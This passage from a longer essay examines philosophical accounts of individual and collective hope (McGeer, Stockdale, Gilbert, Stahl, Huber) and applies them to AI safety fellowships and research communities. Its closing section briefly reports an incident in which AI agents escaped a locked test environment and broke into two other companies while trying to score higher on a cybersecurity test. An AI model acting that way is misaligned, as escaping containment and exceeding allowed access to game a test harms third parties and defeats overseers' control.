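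People with wishful hope leave the work to outside forces. In George Eliot's *Middlemarch*, Fred Vincy owes £160 and feels sure that a present from his uncle, a run of luck or some clever horse trading will pay it off. He persuades a friend to guarantee the loan, but the money never comes, and the friend's wife and daughter lose their savings paying the debt.

People with wilful hope fixate on their goal and will do anything to reach it. The banker Nicholas Bulstrode believes that God has chosen him as an instrument. A rich widow will not marry him until she has searched for her missing daughter. He finds the daughter but hides this from the widow, and later inherits the whole fortune, telling himself he will put it to better use. McGeer thinks people like Bulstrode plan well but depend on success for their sense of worth, treat other people as means, and deceive themselves about their motives.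 She thinks both wishful and wilful hope can easily turn into despair, because neither prepares a person for failure.

Responsive hope adjusts to the facts and to other people, and McGeer thinks we learn it through scaffolding. The psychologist Jerome Bruner used this term for how parents support a child's early efforts. A baby babbles "mamamama", the mother answers as if the baby had spoken, and over many exchanges the baby learns to mean something by the sound. Among adults, scaffolding has to leave the other person in charge. In *Middlemarch*, when the doctor Tertius Lydgate falls under suspicion in a patient's death, Dorothea Brooke tells him that she knows he did nothing dishonourable and asks him to explain everything. He begins to recover confidence in himself, though she does not predict that his plans will succeed.

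McGeer thinks a friend should sometimes challenge a person's goal, or their means of pursuing it, rather than endorse whatever they hope for. She concedes that a supportive community may not make any specific hope more likely to come true, but she expects it to keep disappointment from turning into lasting despair.

McGeer extends the account to groups only at the end. In her view, hope becomes collective when people see themselves as acting together for ends they jointly endorse. She reasons that people who support one another's hopes will tend to discover or create common ones. They will discuss what those hopes are worth, look for ways to achieve them, and change their aims together if their efforts fail. She admits that she has little to say on the topic. The step from mutual support to common hopes is the weak one, because friends can support each other for years in projects that have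 nothing in common, or that conflict.

### An AI safety fellowship

Many people enter AI safety through a reading group or fellowship, where a small group meets regularly with a facilitator to discuss readings and sometimes work on projects. One facilitator wrote on a forum that these weekly meetings were inspiring. The fellows (engineers, scientists and newcomers from other backgrounds) anticipated the readings' arguments and asked clever questions, and some redirected their careers. The facilitator acknowledged that time might be short and that basic conceptual problems remained unsolved, but found it steadying to remember the mood of the meetings in moments of despair.

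This resembles Stockdale's marcher, who becomes more hopeful among other marchers. But it is one person's report, and the fellows may have felt differently. The facilitator also concluded that people will find a solution because one is possible. The possibility is enough for hope, but it does not support the prediction. This reasoning does little harm as private encouragement on a bad day, but it would be a bad thing to teach a cohort whose members are trying to estimate their chances honestly.

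Save Our Schools, Stitzlein's university course on the problems of American schools, suggests a better model. Her students first listened to teachers and nonprofits to learn what people had already tried. They studied the history and the research, volunteered locally, and wrote letters to newspapers arguing for changes. At the end they presented proposals to a panel of state legislators. An AI safety fellowship could copy most of this. Fellows could interview working researchers about failed projects, choose an open problem small enough for a few weeks' work, and present their results to someone in a position to use them.

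They could also write down their expectations before testing anything. Suppose a cohort gives a 40 percent chance that a published method for detecting deception will work on a newer AI model. The fellows expect a method that works to pass their small test 80 percent of the time, and one that doesn't to pass 30 percent of the time. If the method fails the test, Bayes' rule gives its new chance of working as

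(0.4 × 0.2) / (0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.7) = 0.16.

Their credence in the method should fall from 40 to 16 percent. Even after this bad news, they can try a larger test or move to a different method, and either choice would exercise the habit Stitzlein describes.

Other practices would teach only cheerfulness. A facilitator might open each meeting with good news, assign only success stories, praise every project, or ask a fellow who puts the chance of catastrophe at 90 percent to end on a positive note. A fair test of whether a practice involves inquiry is whether it could lead a fellow to abandon a plan or lower an estimate, and none of these could. Asking for a positive note would also teach fellows to hide how likely they think catastrophe is. McGeer thinks people need emotional support after a disappointment, but a facilitator can give it without pretending that a failed project succeeded.

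McGeer's categories help identify two other ways hope can go wrong. A fellow hopes wishfully if she reads the papers and assumes that a brilliant researcher or a sensible government will solve the problem. A fellow who believes she must solve it herself, and hides a bad result for the sake of the cause, is closer to Bulstrode. A facilitator could discourage this by treating a well-documented failure as a real contribution.

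Facilitators should also ask how the fellows' hopes fit together. Stitzlein quotes the educational theorist Gert Biesta, who thinks teachers should question students' hopes as well as support them. He thinks it matters more whether a hope is compatible with other people's hopes than whether it is realistic. Both questions matter in AI safety. One fellow may hope to join a leading AI company and make its systems safer, while another hopes that governments will stop the company from building those systems. The fellows don't need to settle this disagreement during the fellowship, but they should know about it before anyone describes them as hoping together.

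### Whether hope can be taught

Stitzlein's evidence is thin. She told Young that her course, Save Our Schools, had significantly affected some policies and practices in Ohio's schools, but this is her own account, with no comparison group. Even if it is accurate, a change in policy does not show that the students who proposed it formed a lasting habit. Her book also includes a case study of Mikva Challenge's curricula, in which children practise citizenship in the present. A case study can show what such teaching looks like, but it cannot separate the effect of the lessons from the character of the people who took them.

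Stitzlein also cites studies from the pandemic that connect hope with well-being, but these don't show whether hope can be taught. McGeer's evidence comes from research on infants and from a novel, and she describes her account of how children come to hope as speculative. Higher scores on Snyder's scale after a course would not settle whether hope can be taught either, because the scale measures confidence more than a readiness to revise one's goals.

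Many fellowships receive more applications than they can accept, so organisers could produce better evidence by choosing at random among equally qualified applicants, or by assigning cohorts at random to different programmes. A year later, they could ask who was still working on the problem and who had changed a plan in response to evidence. Without such a comparison, a hopeful cohort shows little about the effect of the teaching, because people who apply to an AI safety fellowship probably already think their efforts might matter.

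### Who is responsible for the problem

Teaching people to hope could also shift responsibility from institutions to individuals. Stitzlein makes this complaint about grit, and her critics can make it about her own proposal. If a school has overworked its teachers, offering them a workshop on hope may imply that their attitude is the problem. Duncan-Andrade (2009), in *Note to Educators*, accuses many urban schools in the United States of giving their students false hope. One of his three kinds of false hope, "hokey hope", is the promise that hard work will bring success, which ignores the unequal conditions in which young people work. He contrasts it with a "critical hope" that sustains an education aimed at relieving undeserved suffering.

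Stitzlein accepts much of this. She repeats the philosopher Winston Thompson's warning that leaders can use hope to distract citizens from noticing present injustices or speaking out against them. She told Young that some leading scholars of colour now argue for withdrawing from the kind of political life she recommends and building protective communities of their own. She said her background may limit her understanding of the despair behind that choice.

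Her defence is that the habit includes dissent, so students who learn it will ask who created the conditions they are enduring. Hytten's version is stronger because it requires them to act on the answer. The defence works only if those who teach the habit accept criticism of themselves. A school that praised student activism until the students criticised the principal would not be teaching this habit.

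In AI safety the gap between responsibility and power is especially wide. A few companies and governments decide which systems get built and how quickly, and a fellow can do excellent work without influencing any of them. An organiser who tells her that the outcome depends on her determination is misleading her about who controls it. Organisers could instead help fellows work out which conditions of success they can affect, which depend on developers or legislators, and how to put pressure on those people. If a fellow loses hope because she has no mentor and her funding ends in three months, the organisers should try to find her a mentor and more money before offering her a session on resilience.

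## Whether a group can hope when some members do not

McGeer expected people who support one another to arrive at common hopes, but she said little about how a hope comes to belong to a group. Stockdale offers an explanation that allows some members of a hopeful group to have no hope of their own. If she is right, an AI safety team could hope together even if some of its members despair when they think about the problem on their own.

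### How acting together produces hope

The philosopher Sally Scholz holds that people would have no reason to act together against injustice unless they already hoped. Stockdale thinks people sometimes act together first and come to hope later, when they discover that others are ready to stand with them. Some people joined the Me Too movement because they had lost hope that courts and employers would help survivors of sexual violence. Stockdale cites the Canadian writer Rita Wong, who took part in a Healing Walk through the tar sands of Alberta. Wong thought that on her own she would have despaired at the scale of the destruction. Among the other walkers she still felt sick, but she also felt quietly hopeful.

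In Stockdale's account, hope is collective when it meets three conditions:

1. At least some other people share the hope.
2. Acting together causes or strengthens their favourable view of the possibility, along with the hopeful feelings that go with it.
3. Members express their hope to one another, and this produces an emotional atmosphere of hope that extends across the group.

The widespread hope for happiness meets only the first condition.

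To explain the atmosphere, Stockdale describes a room full of supporters listening to a feminist activist. Each listener responds to the speaker's words and tone and to the faces and voices of the people around her. She begins to see the goal more favourably, and smiles, nods or cheers. Her neighbours notice and become more hopeful, and their reactions affect her in turn. Stockdale thinks the sense that "I am hoping" eventually becomes the sense that "we are hoping together". She takes the idea of emotional convergence partly from the philosopher Joel Krueger, who describes how the music and other people's tears at a funeral shape each mourner's grief.

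Collective hope does not require every member to feel the same thing. Indigenous women and white women at a rally may both hope for gender justice, but an Indigenous speaker's call to action will probably affect them differently. Stockdale admits that such differences make the hope collective in a weaker sense. She suspects that anyone who insists on identical feelings will end up denying that collective emotions exist.

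Most of her examples come from protest movements, but she allows that other groups might hope collectively, such as the doctors, psychologists, social workers and nurses who treat the same psychiatric patient and may share a hope that the patient will get better. A team of AI safety researchers is more like this care team than a protest march. Its members divide up the work, see each other often, and probably cheer together less than marchers do.

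### Joining a hope that one lacks alone

Stockdale claims that a person can share in a collective hope without having an individual one. She imagines a man who supports the women's movement but sees no hope of achieving gender justice on his own. She adds that she, as a woman, might not hope that sexist oppression will ever end. If they both commit to the cause with others and show up to act, they may still find themselves sharing the movement's hope.

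Her description of collective hoping removes most of the apparent contradiction. People who hope collectively want the outcome, believe that success is possible but not certain, and see that possibility more favourably because they are taking part. The despairing man already has the desire and the belief. He lacks only the favourable view, which the group can give him while he is with them. So he does feel hope at the march, although he could not sustain it alone.

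Stockdale imagines some people attending a rally against an oil pipeline out of duty, with no hope of stopping it. If the speeches do not move them, they do not share the collective hope, but the group can still have it, because the first condition requires only "some others". She does not say how many. Two hopeful people might create an atmosphere in a team of five, but they would be unlikely to do so in a crowd of a thousand.

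Stockdale also uses the pipeline to distinguish modest from utopian hope. A modest hope is for a small victory, such as stopping this one pipeline, while a utopian hope is for a moral ideal, such as a completely just society where the only moral work left is to maintain it. People can have the modest hope without the utopian one. Rebecca Solnit, a writer and activist, believes in a better world but never a perfect one, and the philosopher Kathryn Norlock thinks human beings are too imperfect for evil ever to end. Stockdale shares their doubts, but she thinks John Rawls was entitled to his hope for a just society. She thinks neither kind of hoper does anything wrong, as long as utopian hopers are realistic about how much injustice exists now and modest hopers stay committed to the work.

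One defence of utopian hope relies on its vagueness. If someone hopes that justice will prevail "someday", no single defeat proves them wrong. They can give up on seeing it in their lifetime and still work towards it, which Milona calls patient hope. The hope of avoiding AI catastrophe is harder to defend this way. A movement that fails to stop a pipeline can oppose the next one, but nobody can try again after human extinction. A researcher who expects dangerous systems within five years also cannot postpone her hope to a later century.

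### Gilbert's joint commitments

Stockdale also explains what turns a crowd into a group with a goal of its own, drawing on the philosopher Margaret Gilbert. In *A Simple Theory of Acting Together*, Gilbert (2022) describes José and Marta, who are walking to the bank together. If José stops halfway, Marta can rebuke him and demand that he go on, but it is not obvious that a passer-by could do either. José needs Marta's agreement to go home without fault. Gilbert thinks that reaching the bank is their collective goal even if neither of them wants to get there. Marta may be planning to start a quarrel halfway, and José may be planning to complain about his knee, so that they will both give up.

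She explains these facts by joint commitment, a commitment that people make together and that is not the sum of their personal commitments. People create one when each openly expresses readiness to enter it and everyone knows that the others have done so. Unless they have agreed otherwise, no one can cancel it alone, and each owes it to the others to do their part. This obligation is not a moral one. People who are jointly committed to doing something wrong can hold one another to it, although they ought not to. For two people, A and B, Gilbert's definition of a collective goal is:

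A and B have *G* as their collective goal if and only if they are jointly committed to endorse *G* as a body.

People endorse a goal "as a body" when they act and speak together, in the relevant ways, as a single person who endorsed it would. Gilbert thinks the account also works for larger groups, including those whose members do not know one another.

Stockdale accepts this account of goals. She says she could be jointly committed to gender justice as part of Me Too even if she thought pursuing it alone was futile. But Gilbert also applies joint commitment to emotions. In *Collective Guilt and Collective Guilt Feelings* (2002), she argues that a group feels guilt when its members are jointly committed to feel guilt as a body. Members may feel pangs of guilt as a result.

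León and Zahavi (2019), in *How We Feel*, discuss a later example of hers, in which Alice, Ben and Chris are jointly committed to be excited that Stella has won a prize. If Alice angrily asks why Stella had to win another one, Ben and Chris can rebuke her. None of the three needs to feel excited, because the commitment concerns how they behave in public. Gilbert's formula applied to hope would read:

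The members of a group collectively hope for *p* if and only if they are jointly committed to hope for *p* as a body.

Stockdale rejects this view because she thinks it requires people to endorse their emotion too strongly. In her account, people commit themselves to a goal and then get swept up in hope without having committed to hoping. León and Zahavi make a similar point with two friends enjoying a film together. If one stops enjoying it, the other has no right to rebuke him. León and Zahavi add that emotions often overwhelm us, and that joint commitment has little relevance to feelings we do not directly control.

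Wilkins (2002), in *Joint Commitments*, objects instead that Gilbert's collective guilt is a judgement that nobody needs to feel. This weakens Gilbert's account of hope less than her account of guilt, because on the standard account an individual's hope consists of a desire and a belief, and neither has to feel like anything. Someone who accepts that account can hardly insist that a group's hope must include a feeling. The objection about rebukes is harder to answer. A researcher who says "I can't see this working any more" has broken a commitment only if she committed to being hopeful, and few teams ask for that. Most ask members to commit to a project and let them feel about it as they like, which is how Stockdale thinks movements work.

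A loose network may not have any joint commitments. *The conditions of collectivity* (Stahl, 2014) uses Gilbert's arguments to conclude that people can intend or believe things together only because of complex social practices. This is a problem for AI safety communities, which have no formal membership. The staff of an institute, or a local PauseAI group, have presumably shown one another that they are ready to pursue a goal together, but someone who reads a forum and agrees with half the posts has not. Gilbert describes a looser arrangement in which two people meet on the street and walk together for as long as it suits them both, and either may stop without asking the other. Many people seem to be involved in AI safety in this way, so joint commitments are probably more common in particular teams and campaigns than across the communities.

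### Adding up individual hopes

Reductive accounts avoid these difficulties by treating a group's hope as nothing more than the hopes of its members. In the simplest version, a group hopes when all or most of its members do. This removes the need to explain how a group itself could have an emotion. Connor, in *Collective Emotions*, argues that it is easier to see a group mind at work when people deliberate together than to see how a group could feel, since a group that felt things would need a body as well as a mind.

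An article in The Philosopher describes an emerging consensus among philosophers of emotion that people do not share an emotion merely by having the same feelings at the same time about the same thing. León and Zahavi agree, although they reject Gilbert's alternative. They cite an experiment that Moll and colleagues ran with 14-month-old infants. An infant and an adult became excited together about an object that kept reappearing in unexpected places, then handled two other objects more calmly. Later the adult looked excitedly at all three and asked the infant for "it", without saying which one she meant. Most infants gave her the object they had been excited about together. The results were different when another adult asked, or when the infant had only watched the first adult's excitement. The infants apparently remembered which object they had shared excitement about and with whom.

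The experiment suggests that sharing an emotion involves more than two people having it at once. But a reductive account can allow for this by including the members' awareness of one another and their effects on one another. *What makes a social emotion?* takes a similar approach to anger. People who show anger to each other are negotiating their relationship, which neither can settle alone. The article treats this process as collective but avoids calling it a collective emotion.

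Stockdale rejects reductive accounts of collective hope, but her own view is closer to them than this suggests. She says that individuals feel the hope, not a movement with a mind of its own, though the feeling of hoping as a "we" cannot easily be reduced to individual hopes. A defender of the reductive view could answer that this feeling is part of each member's own experience. AI safety communities do not need to settle this dispute. It matters more to them whether hope can spread between members, because if it can, a despairing member could come to share it by joining in.

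### Holding hope for others

Stockdale says less about how an atmosphere of hope gets started. If nobody in the room has any hope, nobody will smile or cheer, so hope cannot spread. In *The Generative Power of Collective Hope* (2024), the philosopher Maggie Fife argues that some members have to "hold hope" for the group by sustaining their individual hope and supporting other members' capacity to hope.

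Fife uses the prison abolition movement as her example and responds to critics who think political hope is naive, impractical or even counterproductive. She argues that collective hope can sustain people's existing political commitments and generate new ones, and that it motivates people through shared imagination. People can imagine success without thinking it likely, so a pessimist can take part.

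Wong's account of one walk cannot settle whether someone must hold hope first. She found hope in her co-walkers' efforts, which may have come from anger or duty. If they did, a group could begin with commitment alone and become hopeful once its members saw how committed the others were. But some of her co-walkers may have been hopeful all along.

Fife's idea resembles McGeer's scaffolding, except that the support goes to a whole group. It would let an AI safety team include people who have despaired without treating them as a problem to fix. Its weakness is that the team would depend on whoever holds the hope. If two people in a team of ten hold it and both leave, the others may have little to sustain them.

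Some people may also not want anyone to hold hope for them. Inquest's *In Defense of Hopelessness*, which is also about prison abolition, warns that a movement that overestimates the importance of hope may alienate people who find hoping difficult. Someone who wants to hold hope for a pessimistic colleague should therefore be careful. She could ask what a good outcome would require and offer to work on part of it with him, without telling him that his estimate is too low.

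### Five colleagues

Suppose five colleagues at a small institute all want humanity to avoid AI catastrophe, and each states the probability that it will. Nadia says 0 percent, Oscar 2, Priya 10, Quinn 50 and Rosa 90. The mean is

(0 + 2 + 10 + 50 + 90) / 5 = 30.4 percent.

None of the colleagues believes this figure, and even the nearest estimate, Quinn's, is almost 20 points away. The geometric mean, which multiplies the five probabilities and takes the fifth root, is zero because Nadia's estimate is zero. The same opinions therefore produce one average within the range that hope requires and another outside it, so we cannot use an average to determine whether the colleagues hope together.

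Suppose also that Priya, Quinn and Rosa are hopeful on their own, while Oscar despairs whenever he thinks about the problem by himself. The accounts then give these answers:

| Account | Nadia (0%) | Oscar (2%) | The group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reductive: all members must hope | Does not hope | Does not hope | Does not hope |
| Reductive: most members must hope | Does not hope | Does not hope | Hopes, because three of the five do |
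| Stockdale | Can share the goal but not the hope | Can share the hope while acting with the others | Hopes if the atmosphere forms |
| Gilbert | Can join in the hope | Can join in the hope | Hopes if all five jointly commit to hoping |

On all of these accounts, someone can think the outcome unlikely and still share the hope. In the first two rows, the obstacle for Oscar is his despair. On Stockdale's account, he can share the hope. He already wants the outcome and thinks it possible, so he needs only the favourable view, which he might get from working with the others.

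Nadia can still be jointly committed to the project. Marta was jointly committed to reaching the bank even though she planned to sabotage the walk, and Nadia plans no sabotage. She may work from a sense of duty, or because she thinks the research will do good in other ways. But collective hope, as Stockdale describes it, includes the belief that success is possible, which Nadia lacks. Her colleagues' enthusiasm may cheer her up, but she will not share their hope unless she comes to think they have some chance of success.

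Few people in AI safety are likely to believe that the chance of a good outcome is exactly zero. Someone who says "zero" may mean "less than 1 percent", which is enough for hope. Someone who really means zero and follows Bayes' rule will never change her mind, because zero multiplied by anything is still zero. Forecasters usually avoid estimates of zero for that reason, and none of the 59 leaders in the February 2026 survey gave one.

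Gilbert's formula would let Nadia join in the hope as well, because it does not depend on her private beliefs and feelings. But all five would then be committed to acting, as far as possible, like one hopeful person. A hopeful person can say that the chance of success is 2 percent but not that it is zero, so Oscar could state his estimate freely, while the others could rebuke Nadia if she said at a meeting that the plan had no chance. That would be a bad rule for a research institute, because Nadia may have found a fatal flaw in the plan. The five would do better to commit to the goal without committing to hope.

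They could then still hope together in Stockdale's sense, but only if the hopeful members show their hope to the others. If Priya, Quinn and Rosa each work alone and never mention their hopes, the institute has no collective hope, even though three of its employees are hopeful.

### When people go home

Stockdale asks which hopes people should try to keep after a gathering ends and they return to their everyday lives. But if the atmosphere is part of what makes a hope collective, the collective hope may end when they leave. On that view, if the five colleagues spend only two hours of a forty-hour week together, their collective hope could exist for at most 5 percent of their working time.

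Stockdale could accept that collective hope lasts only while a group is gathered, since she writes of collective hope "episodes". But she also says that hope was central to the civil rights movement, presumably not only during its marches. A better answer is that the joint commitment continues between gatherings, and members remain ready to hope together when they next meet. This would make collective hope something like a habit in Stitzlein's sense, which regular meetings could strengthen. Gilbert's formula, however, could make collective hope last too long. A joint commitment lasts until the parties end it together, so a group could count as hopeful after all its members had despaired.

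The internet raises another difficulty, because people on a forum cannot see or hear one another react. A supportive comment may arrive two days later, and most readers never respond. Some of Stockdale's examples suggest that hope can spread over a distance. Wong drew hope partly from people who could not make the journey and had asked the walkers to carry their wishes and prayers. Stockdale also mentions the hope that many people felt during Oprah Winfrey's speech at the Golden Globes in 2018, which most of them presumably watched on television. But television viewers cannot easily affect one another, as Stockdale's third condition requires. Video calls and small working groups meet that condition better than a forum does, so a community that meets mostly online may have many small collective hopes but no single large one.

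Emotions other than hope can spread in the same way. Lacelle-Webster (2024) observes in *The Political Work and Experience of Hoping with Others* that collective action is uncertain and that people bring both hope and fear to it. If several respected researchers say at a meeting that they expect to fail, a hopeful newcomer may go home in despair. Nearly all of Stockdale's examples are of gatherings that produced hope, though she does not claim that gatherings always do.

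Even when a gathering produces hope, the feeling is not itself a reason to hope. Stockdale describes hope as a largely passive response, like perception, and perceptions can mislead. She accepts that a hope can reflect well on a person and still not fit the evidence. A crowd does provide some evidence. If thousands of people march for a halt to AI development, a campaigner learns something about how many others will act, which bears on the chance of political success. But applause at a technical talk gives a researcher almost no evidence about whether the method works.

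A group could check for this by asking members to write down their estimates before and after an inspiring meeting. If Oscar arrives at 2 percent and leaves at 30, his odds of success have risen from 2:98 to 30:70, a factor of 21. To justify the change, he would need evidence 21 times as likely if humanity avoids catastrophe as if it does not. His colleagues' enthusiasm is very unlikely to be that strong a piece of evidence, and he may have conformed to their opinion. If he instead leaves with his estimate still at 2 percent and an experiment he wants to try with Priya, he has gained some hope without becoming more confident than his evidence allows.

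## What people who disagree can hope for together

The five colleagues at the imaginary institute wanted the same thing, but many people in AI safety don't. Some hope to make advanced AI safe, and others hope nobody builds it. Political philosophers have studied a similar problem among citizens who live under the same laws but disagree about what justice requires. They have asked whether such citizens can share a hope, and how specific that hope can be.

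### Hoping for an agreement that nobody expects

In an essay that Big Think republished, the philosopher Titus Stahl argues against Spinoza's view that hope shows a lack of knowledge and a weak mind. Spinoza reasoned that people guided by reason rely on hope as little as they can. On that view, politicians should give citizens well-founded expectations and stop talking about hope. Stahl replies that such expectations are of limited use in politics.

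He argues from two claims by the American political philosopher John Rawls. The first is that people in modern societies disagree about what is ultimately valuable, and reasonable argument often cannot settle the matter. If governments should pursue only ends they can justify to every citizen, we can expect them to protect basic rights and democratic decision-making, but not to undertake ambitious redistribution, because people with a very individualistic idea of the good life would reject it. The second claim is that self-respect is the most important social good. Citizens gain it partly from knowing that others are publicly committed to treating them justly, and a commitment to the bare minimum adds little to it.

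Stahl thinks citizens can hope for agreement on a more demanding ideal of justice because such agreement is possible, even though they have no grounds to expect it. When they hope for it together, they show one another that everyone deserves a place in an ambitious project of justice, even though they disagree about what the project should be. This supports their self-respect now, so the hope has some value even if the agreement never comes.

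Not everyone can join in. Stahl thinks a sizeable minority in Europe and the United States rejects the idea of a more ambitious justice altogether, rather than preferring a different version of it. Supporters can each hope these people will change their minds, but they cannot share that hope with them. He believes this is why politicians, who talked about hope constantly around the time of Barack Obama's first campaign, have largely stopped.

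An individualist might find the shared hope less respectful than Stahl supposes. If her neighbours hope that she will one day accept redistribution, they are hoping she will give up her view. Stahl can answer that the content of the project is open, so the neighbours may be the ones who change. This is convincing only if they really would accept that result.

### How much a shared hope can include

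Dana Howard, who follows Rawls more closely, sets a stricter limit. Blöser and colleagues explain that she would confine citizens' hopes to what all their reasonable fellow citizens could publicly affirm. Reasonable people, in Rawls's sense, offer others fair terms of cooperation, keep to those terms if others do, and accept that honest thinkers will reach different conclusions. An achievable ideal could therefore fail Howard's test if some reasonable people could not affirm it.

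Stahl and Howard both expect citizens to go on disagreeing, but they differ over whether citizens may hope together for more than they can now justify to one another, which Howard rules out. Howard's limit makes most sense when someone expresses a hope on other people's behalf. Members of a campaign to halt AI development can hope for a halt together. But if the organiser of a large AI safety conference announces that "we" hope for one, she is also speaking for attendees who think a halt would do more harm than good.

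In *Reconciliation or Anticipation*, Jakob Huber (2024) finds a tension in Rawls, who wanted hope to give citizens some critical distance from their society without losing touch with it. Huber responds by separating individual reasonable hope from collective reasonable hope, with democratic institutions and practices mediating between them. On this model, one citizen could hope for a world without prisons while her fellow citizens, as a body, hope only for fairer sentencing. Debates and elections might later lead them to share her hope.

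It is hard to say what in AI safety could turn a member's private hope into the community's. Forums, conferences and funders spread ideas, but they cannot hold a vote that binds both the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Anthropic, so a hope may become popular among members without the community ever adopting it.

In *Imaginative Hope* (2024), Huber argues that a movement's hope may have to be vague at first, because a vague aim can bring very different people together. Once the movement makes concrete demands, its members have to picture the future they want in more detail, and they may find that they had different futures in mind. Socialists, for example, long avoided describing the economy that would replace capitalism, and Huber cites the view that this harmed their project. According to the publisher's description of his book *Democratic Hope*, due on 15 October 2026, citizens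 who cannot imagine a future they want struggle to form effective groups.

Huber's conditions for hoping together are easier to meet than Stockdale's. He says people hope in a "we-mode" when they hope for the same thing, it concerns their common future, and they know they share it. He borrows most of this from Stockdale but does not require an emotional atmosphere, so strangers who have only met online could qualify.

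### Hoping for the process

Some philosophers avoid the problem of choosing an outcome by placing hope in how citizens make decisions. Blöser and colleagues trace this view to Dewey's experimental theory of democracy. Nancy Snow holds that democratic hope expresses citizens' commitment to democracy and its processes. Michael Lamb thinks citizens' hopes should stay "indeterminate and open-ended", because what they hope for depends on what they decide together. In another work, *Between Presumption and Despair*, Lamb looks for hopes that divided citizens could share and finds help in Augustine, whom many political theorists dismiss as a pessimist. He argues that Augustine encouraged people to hope for worldly goods, provided they kept those hopes in the right order.

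Blöser and colleagues doubt that faith in procedures can still inspire anyone, and ask what happens in a society so divided that citizens are not committed to the same institutions. In a research project on democratic hope that ran from 2018 to 2021, Huber asked whether people can hope if they deeply mistrust their fellow citizens. In an article from the project, Huber argued that hope strengthens trust between citizens, and that a collective hope can grow out of that trust. Li (2023), in *A Kantian Account of Political Hopes as Fundamental Hopes*, replies that people can also build trust in other ways, such as by showing one another empathy.

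Lacelle-Webster pays more attention to what people have to do to hope together. His examples come from a speech by Harvey Milk, the first openly gay man elected to office in California. Milk recalled people standing in silence with candles on Castro Street in San Francisco after the killing of a gay man. They were together, but each was looking for something to give them hope. Lacelle-Webster calls this hoping *alongside* others. Milk also told his audience they had to give young gay people hope, including hope for "a better place to come to" if life at home became unbearable. That hope makes sense only if an organised community exists, and Lacelle-Webster calls it hoping *with* others.

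Lacelle-Webster describes what a community needs in order to hope together by drawing on the political theorist Hannah Arendt, although she distrusted hope and warned that it tempts people to retreat into an imaginary world. Members need places where they can see one another and bring different perspectives to a common problem. They cannot know what the others will do, and none of them can succeed alone. So they make promises about how they will act together, which give the group some stability and which they can renegotiate when circumstances change. His dissertation, *A democratic theory of hope* (2023), gives climate assemblies as an example of an institution that organises hope in this way. In a typical assembly, citizens chosen by lot study climate policy and recommend measures.

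This account suits people who disagree about probabilities, because they can make promises without agreeing on them. A researcher who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent and one who puts it at 90 percent can promise each other that they will publish their failed experiments. Each has a reason to keep the promise, whoever is right about the risk.

### Where the comparison with citizens strains

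The citizens Stahl describes disagree about what is worth wanting, whereas most people in AI safety want to avoid catastrophe but disagree about how likely it is, and often about how to avoid it. Their agreement on the goal should make a shared hope easier, because on the standard account people can hope for the same outcome even if they assign it very different probabilities.

Evidence can also narrow disagreements about probability, which it often cannot do for disagreements about values. In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that two ideally rational people with the same prior probabilities must have the same credence in a claim if their credences are common knowledge, meaning that both know them, both know that both know them, and so on. Real researchers start from different priors and do not fully trust one another's reasoning, so their disagreements persist. Rawls listed complex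 and conflicting evidence first among the causes of reasonable disagreement.

But agreement is worth less to forecasters than to Stahl's citizens, because agreeing on justice is part of what the citizens hope for, whereas forecasters gain nothing by agreeing on a wrong estimate. An AI safety community that hoped for consensus about the risk might push members to pretend to agree, so members would do better to hope that they find out who is right.

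Stahl's point about respect, that citizens who hope together show that each of them deserves justice, would also have to change. Researchers who hope together could show that they regard one another as honest and worth arguing with. A pessimist who plans a project with an optimist and revises it in response to the optimist's objections shows this kind of respect without changing her estimate.

Disagreements about means are closer to the ones Stahl had in mind. Someone may oppose a halt to AI development because she predicts that less careful developers would ignore it. She may also oppose it because it would delay new medicines, and she thinks people who are ill now have a strong claim to them. The second reason is a value judgement, which a better forecast would not settle. AI safety also has its equivalent of the people who reject Stahl's project. A researcher who is certain that AI poses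 no risk of human extinction cannot hope to prevent it, and someone who would welcome machines replacing humanity does not want to prevent it.

### Three objects of hope

Nearly everyone in AI safety communities, from company researchers to PauseAI volunteers, can share the hope that humanity avoids catastrophe. But this hope is too vague to guide decisions. For example, it does not help a graduate choose between joining an AI company and campaigning against it.

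The wide hope can also hide differences in what people want. One member may picture humans controlling very capable AI systems in 2100, while another may picture a world where nobody ever built them. A third may picture AI systems that govern humanity kindly, which the second might call a catastrophe. Following Huber's advice to imagine the future in detail would reveal these differences. Like the hope for a vaccine, the wide hope is minimally shared, so it cannot by itself turn the people who hold it into a group.

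Hope for a particular route gives people more direction. They might hope that researchers solve technical alignment, that governments and companies negotiate a slowdown, or that development halts. Suppose two researchers both put the chance of avoiding catastrophe at 30 percent. Mina thinks 25 points of this come from technical alignment and 5 from a negotiated slowdown, while Tomas reverses the figures. Both have a P(doom) of 70 percent, but Mina will probably want to fund experiments and Tomas diplomacy.

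Mina and Tomas can still share both hopes, because 5 percent is enough for hope. When people can't share a hope for a route, it is usually because some of them do not want it to succeed. Technical alignment has the fewest such opponents. Even a campaigner who wants a halt has reason to hope that alignment research works, in case the companies carry on building, though she may worry that a partial success would reassure governments too soon. A slowdown appeals to people who think the benefits of extra time outweigh the harms of delay. Hope for a halt is the least widely shared, since many company researchers believe they are building something valuable.

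A group that hopes for a single route loses the people who oppose that route, and it has fewer alternatives if the route fails. If a group hopes only for a treaty and legislators reject it, its members lose that hope. They can still hope for the wider goal, but they will need another plan.

People could also hope that the community keeps reasoning and acting well, whatever happens. This hope is the closest to those that Snow and Lamb describe. Even Nadia, who gave humanity no chance of avoiding catastrophe, could share it, because it doesn't require avoiding catastrophe. Fulfilling it also depends mostly on the members, who can check whether they publish their failures, respond to good objections and keep their promises.

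People who disagree can hope together that their community will reason and act well, but the community could do so and everyone could still die. People presumably join AI safety communities to prevent a catastrophe, and few would stay only to belong to a group that reasons well. Members may also disagree about what acting well means. A campaigner who thinks that safety teams make reckless companies look respectable will not agree that joining such a team is acting well. She and the people on those teams would need to agree on some rules of conduct before they could share this hope.

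### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

People with different expectations can make the same request, as a public statement from July 2026 shows. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that on 21 July OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment. The agents had broken into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. A week later, more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies, which build the most capable models, published the statement, called Pacing the Frontier (2026).

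The signatories wrote that the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research. They saw a real risk that progress would then outpace people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, and thought society might need a way to gain time. But every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody has the tools to slow them all down together. The signatories therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development.

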